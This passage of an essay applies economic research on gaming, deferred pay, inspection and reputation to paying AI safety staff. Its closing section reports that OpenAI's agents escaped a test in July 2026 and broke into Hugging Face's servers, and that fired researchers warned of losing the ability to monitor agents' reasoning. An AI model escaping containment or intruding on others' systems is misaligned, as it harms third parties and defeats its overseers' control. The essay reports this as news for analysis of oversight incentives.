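In this example, faking is the better strategy if the bonus requires only one pass, but honest work is better if it requires two or more. If a fake passed 90% of the time, faking would be better no matter how many passes the company required. The example also assumes that each test needs a new fake. If one trick works on every test, adding tests does not help, so the company needs new tests written by people outside the team.

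Klein finds that the option to cheat need not make honest work more expensive for the company. But this result assumes that faking takes as much effort as honest research, and training a model on familiar questions may take far less than making it safe. Later tests take time, so a company with a fixed launch date may have to hold back part of the bonus until after release.

American job-training programmes are an example of how gaming develops over time. From 1982 the US Department of Labor oversaw more than 620 local training centres, and those that performed well received modest budget increases. One important early measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left the programme. A trainee's employment could change from week to week, so a centre's results depended partly on which day it recorded as each trainee's last.

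Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how local managers then learned to improve their numbers, the Department noticed and changed the measures, and the managers adapted again. The managers knew the daily work better than the officials who designed the measures, so the officials could not predict every response. Likewise, researchers who build evaluations at AI developers know far more about a test's weaknesses than the executives who set bonuses.

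*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that agencies timed or otherwise shaped their reports to increase their awards, and that this harmed the programme's true goal. The Department kept using quick measures because accurate ones were slow and expensive. A careful experiment at just 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million.

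In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose a way to detect whether people are gaming a performance measure. An organisation checks how closely the measure follows the true goal before rewarding it, then checks again after rewards begin. If the relationship weakens, people are probably gaming the measure. An AI developer could compare evaluation scores with the problems that appear after release, both for models tested before the scores affected pay and for those tested afterwards. This would require records from many models and tests that stay similar enough to compare.

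### Tolerating early failure

A researcher can also avoid bad news without hiding anything, by choosing only methods that are likely to work. This is a problem for safety research because familiar tests may miss new kinds of flaw. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asks how to pay someone who can idle, use a familiar method or explore a new one that will probably fail. The best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for early success, rewards later success and sometimes pays for early failure.

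Suppose a familiar testing method succeeds in 40% of years. A new method has a 25% chance of working every year and a 75% chance of never working. A researcher who tries the new method and fails in the first year can return to the familiar one in the second. The table shows the researcher's expected earnings over two years if each rewarded success brings $100,000.

| Pay rule | Familiar method | New method |
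|---|---|---|
| Reward success in either year | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Reward success only in the second year | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| Reward success in either year, but dismiss after a first-year failure | $56,000 | $50,000 |

If the company rewards success in both years, the two methods pay the same, so a small dislike of risk is enough to make the researcher choose the familiar one. The company has more to gain from exploration if it can use a successful method for many years. Rewarding only second-year success encourages exploration, because first-year failure doesn't reduce the researcher's pay and first-year success improves the researcher's prospects, while the threat of dismissal discourages exploration.

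The researcher could also idle for the first year, use the familiar method in the second, and earn the same $40,000. If the researcher values the effort of exploring at $20,000, the second-year reward must rise to about $133,000 to prevent this. Manso would reward early failure only when it is especially strong evidence that the researcher tried something new, and would also reward later success so that the researcher doesn't gain by idling. The company must also make a long-term commitment. If it can offer only one year's pay at a time and the new method takes much more effort than the familiar one, no contract will get the researcher to explore.

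### Evidence from a lemonade stand and from biologists

Ederer and Manso tested these predictions in a laboratory in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a reasonably profitable recipe for the business district, but the best location was near a school and required a very different recipe. The table shows how many participants ended the game near the school under each pay scheme.

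| Pay scheme | Share ending at the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| Same, but the game ends after ten rounds if early profits are low | 45% |
| Same threat, with a payment if the game ends early | 65% |

Participants on a fixed wage explored too, but less carefully. Only 55% of them kept full notes of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. This suggests that a salary alone may not be the best way to pay for exploratory safety research. However, a session lasted about an hour, and participants earned $24 on average. Ederer and Manso also set the profit threshold low enough for participants to meet it without exploring, so the threat of an early end discouraged exploration particularly strongly.

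Scientific funding offers evidence from real careers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US non-profit, usually funds biologists for five years at a time and lets them change direction. Its first review is fairly lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment get two more years of reduced funding. A typical National Institutes of Health grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specific project and is harder to renew after a failure.

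*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared Hughes scientists with similar government-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work, which fits the idea that they took more risks.

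The Institute did not choose its scientists at random, and those it chose may have been about to do their best work anyway. Azoulay and colleagues reduced this problem by matching scientists on their earlier records, and talent alone does not easily explain the larger number of flops. But a Hughes appointment also brings prestige and other resources, so tolerance of failure may account for only part of the difference.

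A company can tolerate failure and still offer strong rewards. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020), in *The effects of prize structures on innovative performance*, ran a contest with a large life sciences company. A single prize for the best entry produced more novel work than the same money divided among the ten best. An AI developer might offer one large prize for the most original way to make a model misbehave. But a contest that pays only for the best finding gives testers little reason to report ordinary flaws, which the company also needs to know about.

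### Exploration before a launch

The Hughes comparison is most relevant to long-term alignment and interpretability research. A company could fund such teams for several years, review them lightly at first and reward results that other researchers later find useful. This would be hard to do with a six-month planning horizon.

When a safety team tries a new testing method that fails, it loses time it needed for familiar tests. In the earlier example, six weeks of familiar tests had an 88% chance of finding a serious flaw. If testers spend three of those weeks on a new method that fails, the chance falls to 66%. A company that tolerates failed experiments therefore has to extend the testing period or accept a greater risk of missing the flaw.

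A developer could avoid this choice by having testers try new methods on models it has already released, so that nobody's launch bonus depends on the result. AI developers release models often, so a method that works could prove useful on the next model within months, and the company could pay the main reward then.

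## Paying for harms that appear after launch

A company can pay a launch bonus on the day it releases a model. If someone earned the bonus by skipping safety checks, the harm may appear years later, after they have spent the money and left the company. Companies can reduce this problem with deferred pay, which they hold back until they know the results, and clawback, which takes back pay they have already given.

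Suppose an employee can earn a $200,000 launch bonus by skipping checks. With the checks, there is a 2% chance that the model fails within two years in a way investigators can trace to this employee. Without them, the chance is 10%. Clawing back the bonus after a failure is not enough, because the employee would still keep it 90% of the time. The company has to put other pay at risk. If the employee forfeits an amount K after a traced failure, deterrence requires

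(10% − 2%) × K ≥ $200,000

so K must be at least $2.5 million. An employee who discounts the future at 20% a year treats $1.44 in two years as worth $1 today, which raises the amount to $3.6 million. That is more than two years of average stock pay at OpenAI.

When the threat works, everyone does the checks, so the only people who lose money are careful employees with bad luck. Two in every hundred employees would each forfeit millions of dollars. To make up for this risk, the company would have to add about $50,000 to the present value of each employee's pay, and more for people who dislike risk.

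### How long to hold pay back

Delaying pay for longer gives failures more time to appear, but impatient employees value the money less. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) work out the best compromise in *Only Time Will Tell*. In the table below, an employee's carelessness comes to light quickly at first and then more slowly. The employee discounts at 20% a year, and the company does not discount.

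| Time held back | Extra chance of a traced failure after skipping checks | Pay the company must hold back | Value of that pay today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 points | $4.8 million | $4.0 million |
| 2 years | 8 points | $3.6 million | $2.5 million |
| 3 years | 10 points | $3.5 million | $2.0 million |
| 4 years | 11 points | $3.8 million | $1.8 million |

Deferring pay for three years costs the company the least. Waiting from the second year to the third improves the evidence by 25%, which is more than the 20% in extra pay needed to compensate the employee for the delay. A fourth year improves the evidence by only 10%. In general, the company waits until the evidence is growing no faster than the difference between the employee's discount rate and the company's.

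This rule suits an employee with poor alternatives, whose pay the company can choose freely. If rival offers force the company to offer a package worth $4 million today, it can deter skipping by holding all of it back for one year, at a cost of $4.8 million. Paying half immediately and half after three years would also work but cost about $5.5 million. In a 2019 version of the paper, Hoffmann and colleagues find that the best delay is shorter when the employee has better outside options. When the evidence arrives in bursts, the company may need two payment dates, an early one to make the job attractive and a late one to use the later evidence.

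For AI models, the right delay would depend on the kind of harm. Ordinary faults in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can appear within weeks, but a model that anyone can download may contribute to an attack years later. Developers also replace their models every few months, so evidence about an old model may stop arriving before anyone has learned much about how well its testers did their work.

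### When little pay is left to lose

Most safety staff work on a series of launches, and a failure in one affects how the company can motivate them in the next. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) studies an agent who must keep working to prevent rare but very large losses. One of its motivating cases is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

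In the best contract that Biais and colleagues find, the company pays the agent only after a long enough period without a loss. Each loss then suspends payment and cuts the value of the agent's promised future pay. The cut must be at least as large as the gain from carelessness divided by the extra risk that carelessness creates, the same calculation that gave $2.5 million. Biais and colleagues find that the company should cut no more than this minimum, so that enough promised pay remains to deter carelessness later.

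An employee with $4 million of promised pay would have $1.5 million left after one failure. If skipping checks still raised the risk of failure by 8 percentage points, the remaining pay would deter them from doing so for a bonus of up to $120,000, but not for $200,000. The company could rebuild the promised pay, but until then it should give the employee a smaller job, where skipping checks would gain them only 60% as much as before. It should also expand a person's responsibilities only once they have enough promised pay to lose.

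In this model, the principal can also be society and the agent a whole company. A regulator could then respond to a run of failures by limiting how widely a developer may deploy its models, and relax the limit as the developer's record improves.

### Why deferred pay fails for catastrophes

Someone who cannot pay for all the harm they cause is "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of damage. That person treats the accident as if it would cost only $30,000, and so takes too little care. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

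Suppose skipping a check raises the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected harm is $100 million, far more than the $200,000 bonus. But to deter an employee who cares only about pay, the company would have to put $200 million of that pay at risk, even if the employee didn't discount future losses. That is more than Dario Amodei's 2025 block of restricted stock units was worth at Anthropic's IPO price. An employee with $5 million at stake would be deterred only if skipping the check raised the risk by at least four percentage points.

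Deferring pay also works only if someone is still there after the harm to investigate it and to impose and enforce the penalty. A catastrophe could bankrupt the developer and make its shares worthless, which would punish careful and careless employees alike. In the most extreme case, money would no longer matter to anyone, so deferred pay would add nothing to what employees already stood to lose, whereas they could have spent a launch bonus beforehand.

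Shavell compares strict liability, under which people pay for any harm they cause, with a negligence rule, under which they pay only if they took too little care. The negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take care because proper care removes the penalty entirely. In the two-year example, a company that exempted everyone who had done the checks would need to put $2 million at risk instead of $2.5 million, and careful employees would no longer lose pay through bad luck. But the company would need a reliable way to verify who had done the checks, and it would still impose no penalty until a failure occurred.

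Insurance has a similar problem. Full cover would weaken a developer's reason to test its models, unless the insurer can see how carefully the developer tests and charge less for better testing.

### Inspection before launch

If the company can check the safety work directly, it doesn't have to wait for harm before withholding pay. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models a principal that pays agents a share of their output and inspects some of them at random. Each agent chooses how hard to work and whether to take a costly safety step. Skipping the step sometimes causes a disaster. An agent who skips it earns nothing if an inspector finds out or the disaster happens.

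Without inspection, it may be impossible to pay an agent enough to take the safety step. If the step costs the agent $200,000 and the project can earn at most $10 million, even an agent who received all of the earnings would skip the step when doing so causes disaster less than 2% of the time.

The agents in this model are companies, but the same reasoning applies to an employee. The next table again uses the $200,000 bonus and the two-year failure rates. In the middle column, the employee loses the held-back pay after a bad inspection or a traced failure. In the last column, the company pays at launch and relies on inspection alone.

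| Share of launches inspected | Pay at stake, held back for two years | Pay at stake, released at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 million | No amount is enough |
| 10% | $1.7 million | $2.0 million |
| 25% | $0.94 million | $0.8 million |
| 50% | $0.54 million | $0.4 million |

Once the company inspects more than about 15% of launches, waiting raises the amount it must put at stake, because the employee's impatience outweighs the extra evidence. Inspection also works when the feared harm is rare. In the catastrophe example, if the company inspects one launch in four, a penalty of $800,000 is enough to deter an employee from skipping the check. If the penalty depends on the catastrophe itself, it must be $200 million.

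These results depend on what an inspector can see. Fallah and Jordan assume that an inspection always reveals, before the outcome is known, whether the agent took the safety step. To check this at an AI developer, inspectors would need the model's actual answers, the testers' notes and enough computing time to repeat some tests, because a log of completed tests is not enough. If they notice only half of the skipped work, the amount at stake in the one-in-four example doubles to $1.6 million. They also have to know which checks matter, so inspection helps little against a danger nobody has thought to test for.

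When inspection becomes more expensive, the best contract in the model has fewer inspections and higher pay. When the safety step becomes more expensive, pay also rises, but inspections may become either more or less frequent. With a limited budget and many agents, the principal may ignore those who are costly to inspect and concentrate on the others. Fallah and Jordan point out that agents can therefore gain by making themselves hard to inspect. A safety team with disorganised records could escape scrutiny this way, unless the company treated poor records as a failed inspection.

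### What chief executives do when their shares vest

There is evidence that letting executives sell their equity soon, instead of holding pay back, shortens their horizons. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) compared investment by US companies in quarters when different amounts of the chief executive's shares and options were due to vest. Boards had mostly fixed the vesting schedules years earlier, so a company's current prospects are unlikely to explain them.

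In quarters when chief executives had one standard deviation more equity vesting, they sold about $140,000 more stock. Growth in research and capital spending was lower by an annualised 0.2% of company assets, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. The companies were also more likely to issue optimistic profit guidance, and chief executives tended to sell just after it came out.

Edmans and colleagues could see how much companies invested but not whether the investments were good, so the executives may have been cutting waste. However, they found no improvement in other measures of efficiency, which makes a general drive against waste less likely. Boards might also have timed vesting to coincide with weaker investment opportunities, but the result held when the researchers used only grants at least two years old.

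Safety research, like the spending these executives cut, costs money now and brings benefits later. The finding applies best to people who control budgets and launch dates. Anthropic's equity vests frequently, so no single vesting date is large, but its IPO created dates on which staff could sell many more shares. No published study has examined whether safety spending at an AI developer changes around such dates.

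### Deferred bonuses at British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in Britain and the European Union required banks to hold back part of the bonuses of staff who could expose the bank to serious losses. Banks can cancel this deferred pay if misconduct or large losses come to light, and they can claw back bonuses they have already paid.

In October 2025, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority cut the minimum deferral period for bankers' bonuses to four years for all affected staff (policy statement *PS21/25*, 2025). The minimum had been seven years for some senior managers. Banks must defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, so a banker with a £1 million bonus has to wait for £468,000 of it. The regulator also expects banks to freeze payments to anyone under an investigation that could reduce their pay.

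The PRA based the four-year minimum partly on how long bad decisions take to surface. In its recent cases, 70% of the harmful outcomes came to light within four years, but fewer than half within three. In theory, the length of a deferral should depend on this kind of evidence, which AI developers could collect by recording when each serious flaw in a released model came to light. The four-year minimum still misses the other 30% of these cases, and staff can receive the deferred money in instalments from the start. Regulators rely partly on clawback to cover the rest.

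Some evidence suggests that the rules reduced risk. *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) found that after Britain introduced its first pay code for banks in 2010, the danger British banks posed to the financial system grew less than the danger posed by other British companies. But more bank chief executives left voluntarily, which may have been an unwanted effect of the code.

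Banks may also have adjusted pay in ways that weakened the rules. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, studied six large UK banks from 2014 to 2019. When Britain lengthened the deferral period for some senior staff in 2016, their total pay rose more than that of colleagues whose period stayed the same. The banks could have been compensating them for the longer wait, although promotions and a new accountability regime introduced that year may also have contributed.

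Some banks had been deferring more of each bonus than the law required. They cut this excess by nearly half for the affected staff, so a smaller part of the bonus was at risk for a longer time. The change was small because the excess had averaged only about 5% of bonuses.

A limit on bankers' bonuses caused a clearer problem. From 2014, a bonus could be no larger than fixed pay, or twice fixed pay if shareholders agreed. Fixed pay then grew about 5% more for bankers close to the higher limit than for similar colleagues, with no clear slowdown in the growth of their total pay. Sakalauskaite and Harris note that banks cannot claw back salaries and fixed allowances. An AI developer that capped launch bonuses might likewise move the money into salary. That would weaken the incentive to rush but also leave the company with less pay to withhold after a failure.

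Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) model such rules in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*. They find that moderate deferral requirements reliably increase a manager's efforts to control risk only if the manager has good outside options. Otherwise the effect depends on how quickly information arrives. Very strict requirements always backfire. Leading AI researchers have good outside options, so a moderate rule is more likely to work for them than for most employees.

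### Why vesting shares are a weak substitute

Equity at AI developers vests over several years, like deferred pay, but it normally does not depend on the quality of an employee's safety work. It can still deter carelessness if the company dismisses people when a failure is traced to them and they lose their unvested shares. Someone who skips checks at the start of a $5 million grant that vests evenly over four years will still have $2.5 million unvested after two years, which matches the undiscounted amount in the opening example. The unvested amount falls to $1.25 million after three years and to zero after four, unless the company has made new grants. A new employer may also compensate the employee for the forfeited shares.

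A bank can reduce a person's deferred bonus without dismissing them, and can reclaim a paid bonus from someone who has left. Anthropic's reported clawback for executives relates to its financial accounts, not to harm from its models. British bankers must also hold the shares they receive in the immediate part of their bonus for a year, whereas Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares on the first day of trading.

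AI developers could make staff equity work more like a banker's bonus by delaying the transfer of some vested shares and cancelling them if an investigation finds that the holder skipped required checks. Staff already receive large grants, so this might not require additional shares, though they would probably ask for more in return for the delay and the risk of losing shares. It would do little about harms that appear after the delay ends.

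### When many people contributed to a failure

A serious objection to all these schemes is that one person is rarely responsible for an AI failure. One group trains the model, another tests it, a third builds the filters against misuse, and an executive approves the launch. If investigators can identify who skipped a check in only half of cases, the amount at stake in the opening example doubles to $5 million. If they sometimes blame the wrong person, careful employees will want more pay to accept the risk.

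The company could instead hold back pay from the whole team and cancel it after any serious failure, whoever was responsible. Suppose any one of a team's ten members could raise the chance of failure from 2% to 10% by skipping checks. The company would then need to hold back $2.5 million from each member, or $25 million in all, but would not have to decide whom to blame. Team members would also have a reason to check each other's work, because staying silent about a colleague who skips checks adds $200,000 to their own expected loss.

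The amounts become impractically large when each person has only a small effect on the outcome. If one member's carelessness raises the risk by one percentage point, the company has to hold back $20 million from each member. Team-wide penalties also give everyone a reason to hide a failure after launch, just as shared bonuses for low injury counts may encourage workers to hide injuries. The company could reduce this problem by not penalizing people who report a failure early.

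Team-wide deferral is therefore most practical for the few people who can stop a launch. In a related approach, British banking rules require most senior decision-makers to have clearly assigned responsibilities. Before testing begins, an AI developer could name the executive responsible for a model's safety checks, and hold back that person's pay if it later finds that the checks were skipped. This would be fair only if the executive had the authority to delay the launch.

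## How reputation changes effort and timing

Researchers also work for their reputation, a reward that their employer does not set. Colleagues and future employers judge how good they are, and this judgment affects their next job, pay and standing in the field. Career concerns are the motive to work now to influence that judgment. They can make a safety researcher work hard without a bonus, but mostly early in a career and on work that other people can see.

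### The career-concerns model

Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) sets out the standard version. In it, a researcher's result each year is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Nobody, including the researcher, knows the researcher's ability exactly. Employers see only the result, which they use to update their estimate of ability and set the next year's pay.

The new estimate is a weighted average of what employers believed before and what the latest result suggests. Let h0 stand for how precisely they already know the researcher's ability, and h for how informative the result is, which is higher when luck matters less. The latest result then gets a weight of h/(h0 + h). One more unit of effort improves the result by one unit and raises next year's pay by that fraction of a unit. With two periods, the researcher adds effort until the extra burden, c′(e), equals the gain:

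c′(e) = δ·h/(h0 + h)

Here δ is the weight on next year's pay, written d in the earlier model. If employers learn as much from a newcomer's first result as they already knew about the newcomer, h equals h0 and the reward for a unit of effort is 0.5δ. If they already know nine times as much about an established researcher as they can learn from one result, the reward is 0.1δ.

Employers expect newcomers to work hard and subtract the effect of that effort when they judge ability. A newcomer who put in less effort would produce a worse result than employers expected and look less able, so newcomers have to work hard just to get a fair assessment.

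*Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), a lecture for graduate students at MIT, explains how the incentive changes over a longer career. The table applies the model to two researchers, each with five years left to work. It assumes δ is 0.9 and the burden of effort is ½e², so effort equals the marginal reward for effort.

| Year | Newcomer's effort | Established researcher's effort |
|---|---|---|
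| 1 | 1.03 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Effort falls over time because fewer years of pay remain and each result adds less to a longer record. Reputation therefore concentrates effort at the start of a career, whereas a bonus with a deadline concentrates it at the end of a project. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper, but Holmström's main results still hold.

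The decline is weaker if ability changes over time, because employers then always have something new to learn. This may apply to safety research now. If the job increasingly consists of directing AI agents and reviewing their output, ten years of papers are a weaker guide to how well someone will do it. An established researcher whose record lost most of its predictive value would again have nearly the same incentives as a newcomer.

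In the model, reputation gives researchers less incentive to do long-term alignment work. If luck affects results so much that h is only a ninth of h0, even a newcomer's reward is just 0.1δ. If the result also takes three years to appear, the researcher discounts that reward three times.

### Work that outsiders can see

Career concerns motivate only work that future employers can observe. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) emphasises that the strength of this incentive depends on how information about current work reaches the market.

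Suppose a researcher can write papers or check a model before launch, and employers use both to judge the same ability. Employers learn as much about that ability from a paper as they already knew, and a tenth as much from a confidential check. An hour spent on papers then earns 0.48δ and an hour spent on checks earns 0.05δ. If the two are equally tiring and the researcher cares only about reputation, the researcher spends every hour on papers, just as the builder with a punctuality bonus put every hour into speed.

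Well-known evaluations also help their designers' careers, since many people see the scores and know who designed the tests. Private checks help much less. If a tester finds a flaw and engineers fix it before launch, it looks to outsiders as if there had been no flaw to find.

Even when both tasks are visible, having two of them can weaken incentives. If papers and checks were equally informative, an hour spent on either would earn 0.33δ, less than the 0.5δ for a researcher with papers alone, because employers would spread their attention over two results. *The economics of career concerns, part II* applies this reasoning to government agencies. Officials have weaker incentives when an agency pursues several missions, especially if outsiders are unsure which ones it is pursuing, and stronger incentives when they specialise.

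This is an argument for a separate testing team with a clearly stated job. A company could also name the testers in its system cards and publish enough detail for other experts to judge their work. That would help most with junior testers, whose reputations are still open to change.

### Waiting for a breakthrough

In some kinds of safety research, useful results do not arrive every year. Bonatti and Hörner (2017), in *Career concerns with exponential learning*, study an agent working toward a single breakthrough. Only a skilled agent can achieve one, and effort makes it come sooner. Until then, employers see only failure, grow more doubtful of the agent's skill and pay what they expect the work to be worth. A breakthrough proves the agent's skill and brings higher pay.

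Bonatti and Hörner find that the agent works too little and too late, because a discovery brings the agent only a raise, not its full value. Suppose a proven researcher earns $800,000 a year, an unproven one earns $700,000, and three years remain. A breakthrough now is worth at most $300,000 to the unproven researcher. If unproven researchers earned $500,000, it would be worth up to $900,000. The level of pay does not affect effort in Holmström's model, but in Bonatti and Hörner's, an AI developer that pays promising recruits almost as much as proven researchers weakens their incentive to succeed.

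Effort typically rises and then falls. Employers start out optimistic and pay well, so the agent has little to gain from a breakthrough. As failures reduce pay, a breakthrough would raise it by more, so the agent works harder. Later the agent doubts their own skill and has less time left to enjoy a higher salary, so they work less. An agent who expects to work hard next year also works less this year, because employers will pay for that expected work even without a breakthrough.

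In the model, a penalty for not succeeding by a deadline keeps people working until then, and a large enough penalty can make their effort rise all the way to the deadline. Law firms, for example, often dismiss associates who have not won promotion by a set date.

Bonatti and Hörner show that a company that can commit to several years of pay can bring effort forward more gently by moving pay towards the end, including a lump sum for someone who has still not succeeded. The lump sum should do little to encourage failure, because a skilled researcher will probably succeed before the end and never collect it. It goes mostly to people whose effort would have made no difference. An AI developer could similarly promise severance pay to a researcher whose alignment project has not succeeded after an agreed number of years.

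The available evidence is about pay rather than effort. In one US service company's records from 1969 to 1988, the real wages of junior managers who went eight years without promotion rose at first and then fell, as the model predicts. The same pattern could appear if managers first learned on the job and then disappointed their employers.

Bonatti and Hörner note that bonuses for discoveries are hard to run because it is difficult to decide who deserves the credit, and a discovery's value may take years to appear. Both problems are familiar in safety research. Bonatti and Hörner do not try to explain why companies rely on reputation instead of such bonuses.

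### Reputations built on successes or on accidents

Companies have reputations too, and their incentives depend on what kind of news reaches the public. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a company whose quality depends on its past investment. Customers can't observe quality directly, so the company's reputation is the probability they assign to its quality being high. The higher that probability, the more the company can charge.

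The table shows how much reputation a company can expect to gain, or avoid losing, by having high quality in two cases. In the first, the public learns only from breakthroughs, which prove that quality is high and raise reputation to 100%. In the second, the public learns only from accidents, which prove that quality is low and cut reputation to zero. Both cases assume that these events happen about once a year.

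| Current reputation | Public learns from breakthroughs | Public learns from accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 points | 20 points |
| 50% | 50 points | 50 points |
| 90% | 10 points | 90 points |

When news comes from breakthroughs, companies invest while their reputations are weak and stop once they are strong. Their reputations then decline slowly until investing becomes worthwhile again. When news comes from accidents, companies with strong reputations invest to protect them, while those with weak reputations stop investing. Reputations then move towards either zero or 100%.

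In an early draft, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite eBay research that fits the second case. Sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site. But both cases assume conclusive news. If every signal leaves some doubt about quality and investment is cheap, companies can behave as in the first case, making an effort when their reputation is weak and easing off when it is very strong.

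Within an AI developer, interpretability researchers are closer to the first case because outsiders know them for their discoveries. Testers are closer to the second because outsiders mostly hear of them when they miss something. A tester with a spotless record has a strong reason to protect it, but one whom colleagues already blame for a serious failure has little reputation left to lose. Promised pay creates the same problem after a loss.

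Accidents discipline a company only if the public hears about them. The model assumes companies cannot hide accidents, but real companies sometimes can, and the company with the best reputation gains the most from hiding one.

### When a warning makes a tester look bad

An honest warning can also hurt a tester's reputation. Suppose 90% of models are safe. Half of testers always judge correctly, and the other half are right 60% of the time. Colleagues do not know which group a tester belongs to, and nobody later finds out whether a judgement was right.

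If every tester reports honestly, most warnings are mistakes by weak testers. A warning therefore lowers colleagues' estimate of the chance that a tester is good from 50% to 19%, while an all-clear raises it to 61%. A tester who cares only about looking competent will always give the all-clear, so the reports carry no information. Wolitzky traces this idea to Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 paper on herding in financial markets.

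Finding out the truth only partly helps. If investigators settle every case, a correct warning raises the tester's standing to 63% and a false one reduces it to zero. The tester would then warn only when a flaw seemed more likely than not. An AI developer should want to hear about a 30% chance of a catastrophic flaw, so it has to judge testers on the quality of their evidence as well as on whether they were right.

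Wolitzky describes another way reputation can reward the wrong effort. Customers can see which repairs a mechanic has made but not whether the cars needed them. Dishonest mechanics always replace the engine. An honest mechanic who has, by chance, replaced many engines in a row may therefore try to look honest by only tuning up a car that needs a new engine. Customers who foresee this stop coming. Similarly, a tester who has recommended delaying the last three launches may approve the fourth to avoid looking alarmist, and executives who suspect this have less reason to listen.

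### Two audiences

The discussion so far has covered researchers judged by a single audience. Safety researchers usually have at least two: their employer and the wider safety community, which includes academics, outside evaluators and colleagues at other companies. The employer may value discretion and on-time launches, while the community may value openly shared results and public warnings.

*(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2013) models an agent with two such audiences. In each period the agent does two pieces of work, each of which can please one audience, please the other or be a compromise. Suppose an audience pays 1 for a piece that pleases it, 0.7 for a compromise and nothing for a piece that pleases the other side. A compromise lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2, and work that goes against the agent's own inclination lowers it by 0.5. The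 table shows the results for a researcher who naturally sides with the employer, once both audiences know what to expect.

| The researcher's work | Employer's payment | Community's payment | Researcher's cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pieces please the employer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both pieces are compromises | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| One piece pleases each audience | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

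If both audiences see all the work, a patient researcher can maintain a reputation for compromise and get a payoff of 2.4. If each audience sees only one piece, the researcher is tempted to give each what it wants. Each audience then rewards the researcher less because it suspects that the work it cannot see favours the other side. The researcher's payoff can fall to 1.5, which is lower than it would be with no reputation to protect. Bar-Isaac and Deb find that an agent in this position may do better to give up one audience and serve the other.

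*What is a good reputation?* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2014) adds that a stronger reputation is not always more beneficial when audiences are mixed. Outsiders may discount the assurances of a researcher known for total loyalty, while one known for total independence may lose access to confidential work.

Confidentiality puts AI safety researchers closer to the unfavourable case, because their employer sees internal tests while the community sees papers and public statements. The model exaggerates the conflict by assuming that the two audiences want opposite things. Both want to avoid a disaster, and a careful published report on an AI system's risks can serve both.

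### Lower pay for freedom to publish

Publishing is the main way to reach the second audience, and scientists appear to accept lower pay for the freedom to do it. This is hard to see in ordinary pay data. Suppose a very able scientist is offered $600,000 with freedom to publish and $650,000 without it, while a less able one is offered $400,000 and $450,000. If the first takes the job that allows publishing and the second takes the one that doesn't, comparing their salaries would suggest that publishing raises pay by $150,000, although each scientist would give up $50,000 by choosing the job that allows it.

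*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist received. Jobs that offered more scientific freedom paid less, even among jobs outside universities. The result depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

The pay gap may reflect the career benefits of publishing as well as scientists' enjoyment of it. In the career-concerns model, papers let other employers learn more from a researcher's results, so accepting a lower salary now may lead to a higher one later. Sauermann and Roach note that scientists in industry may have to choose between publishing and pay when they choose an employer. An AI developer that restricts publication could therefore lose safety researchers, or have to pay them more, even if their work inside the company stays the same. Job offers made to biologists decades ago do not show how much more it would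 have to pay.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

The two audiences clashed openly in October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which investigated how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems.

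OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that people there debated safety every day. It did not publish details of its investigation.

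The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said talking to METR was his job, and he believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

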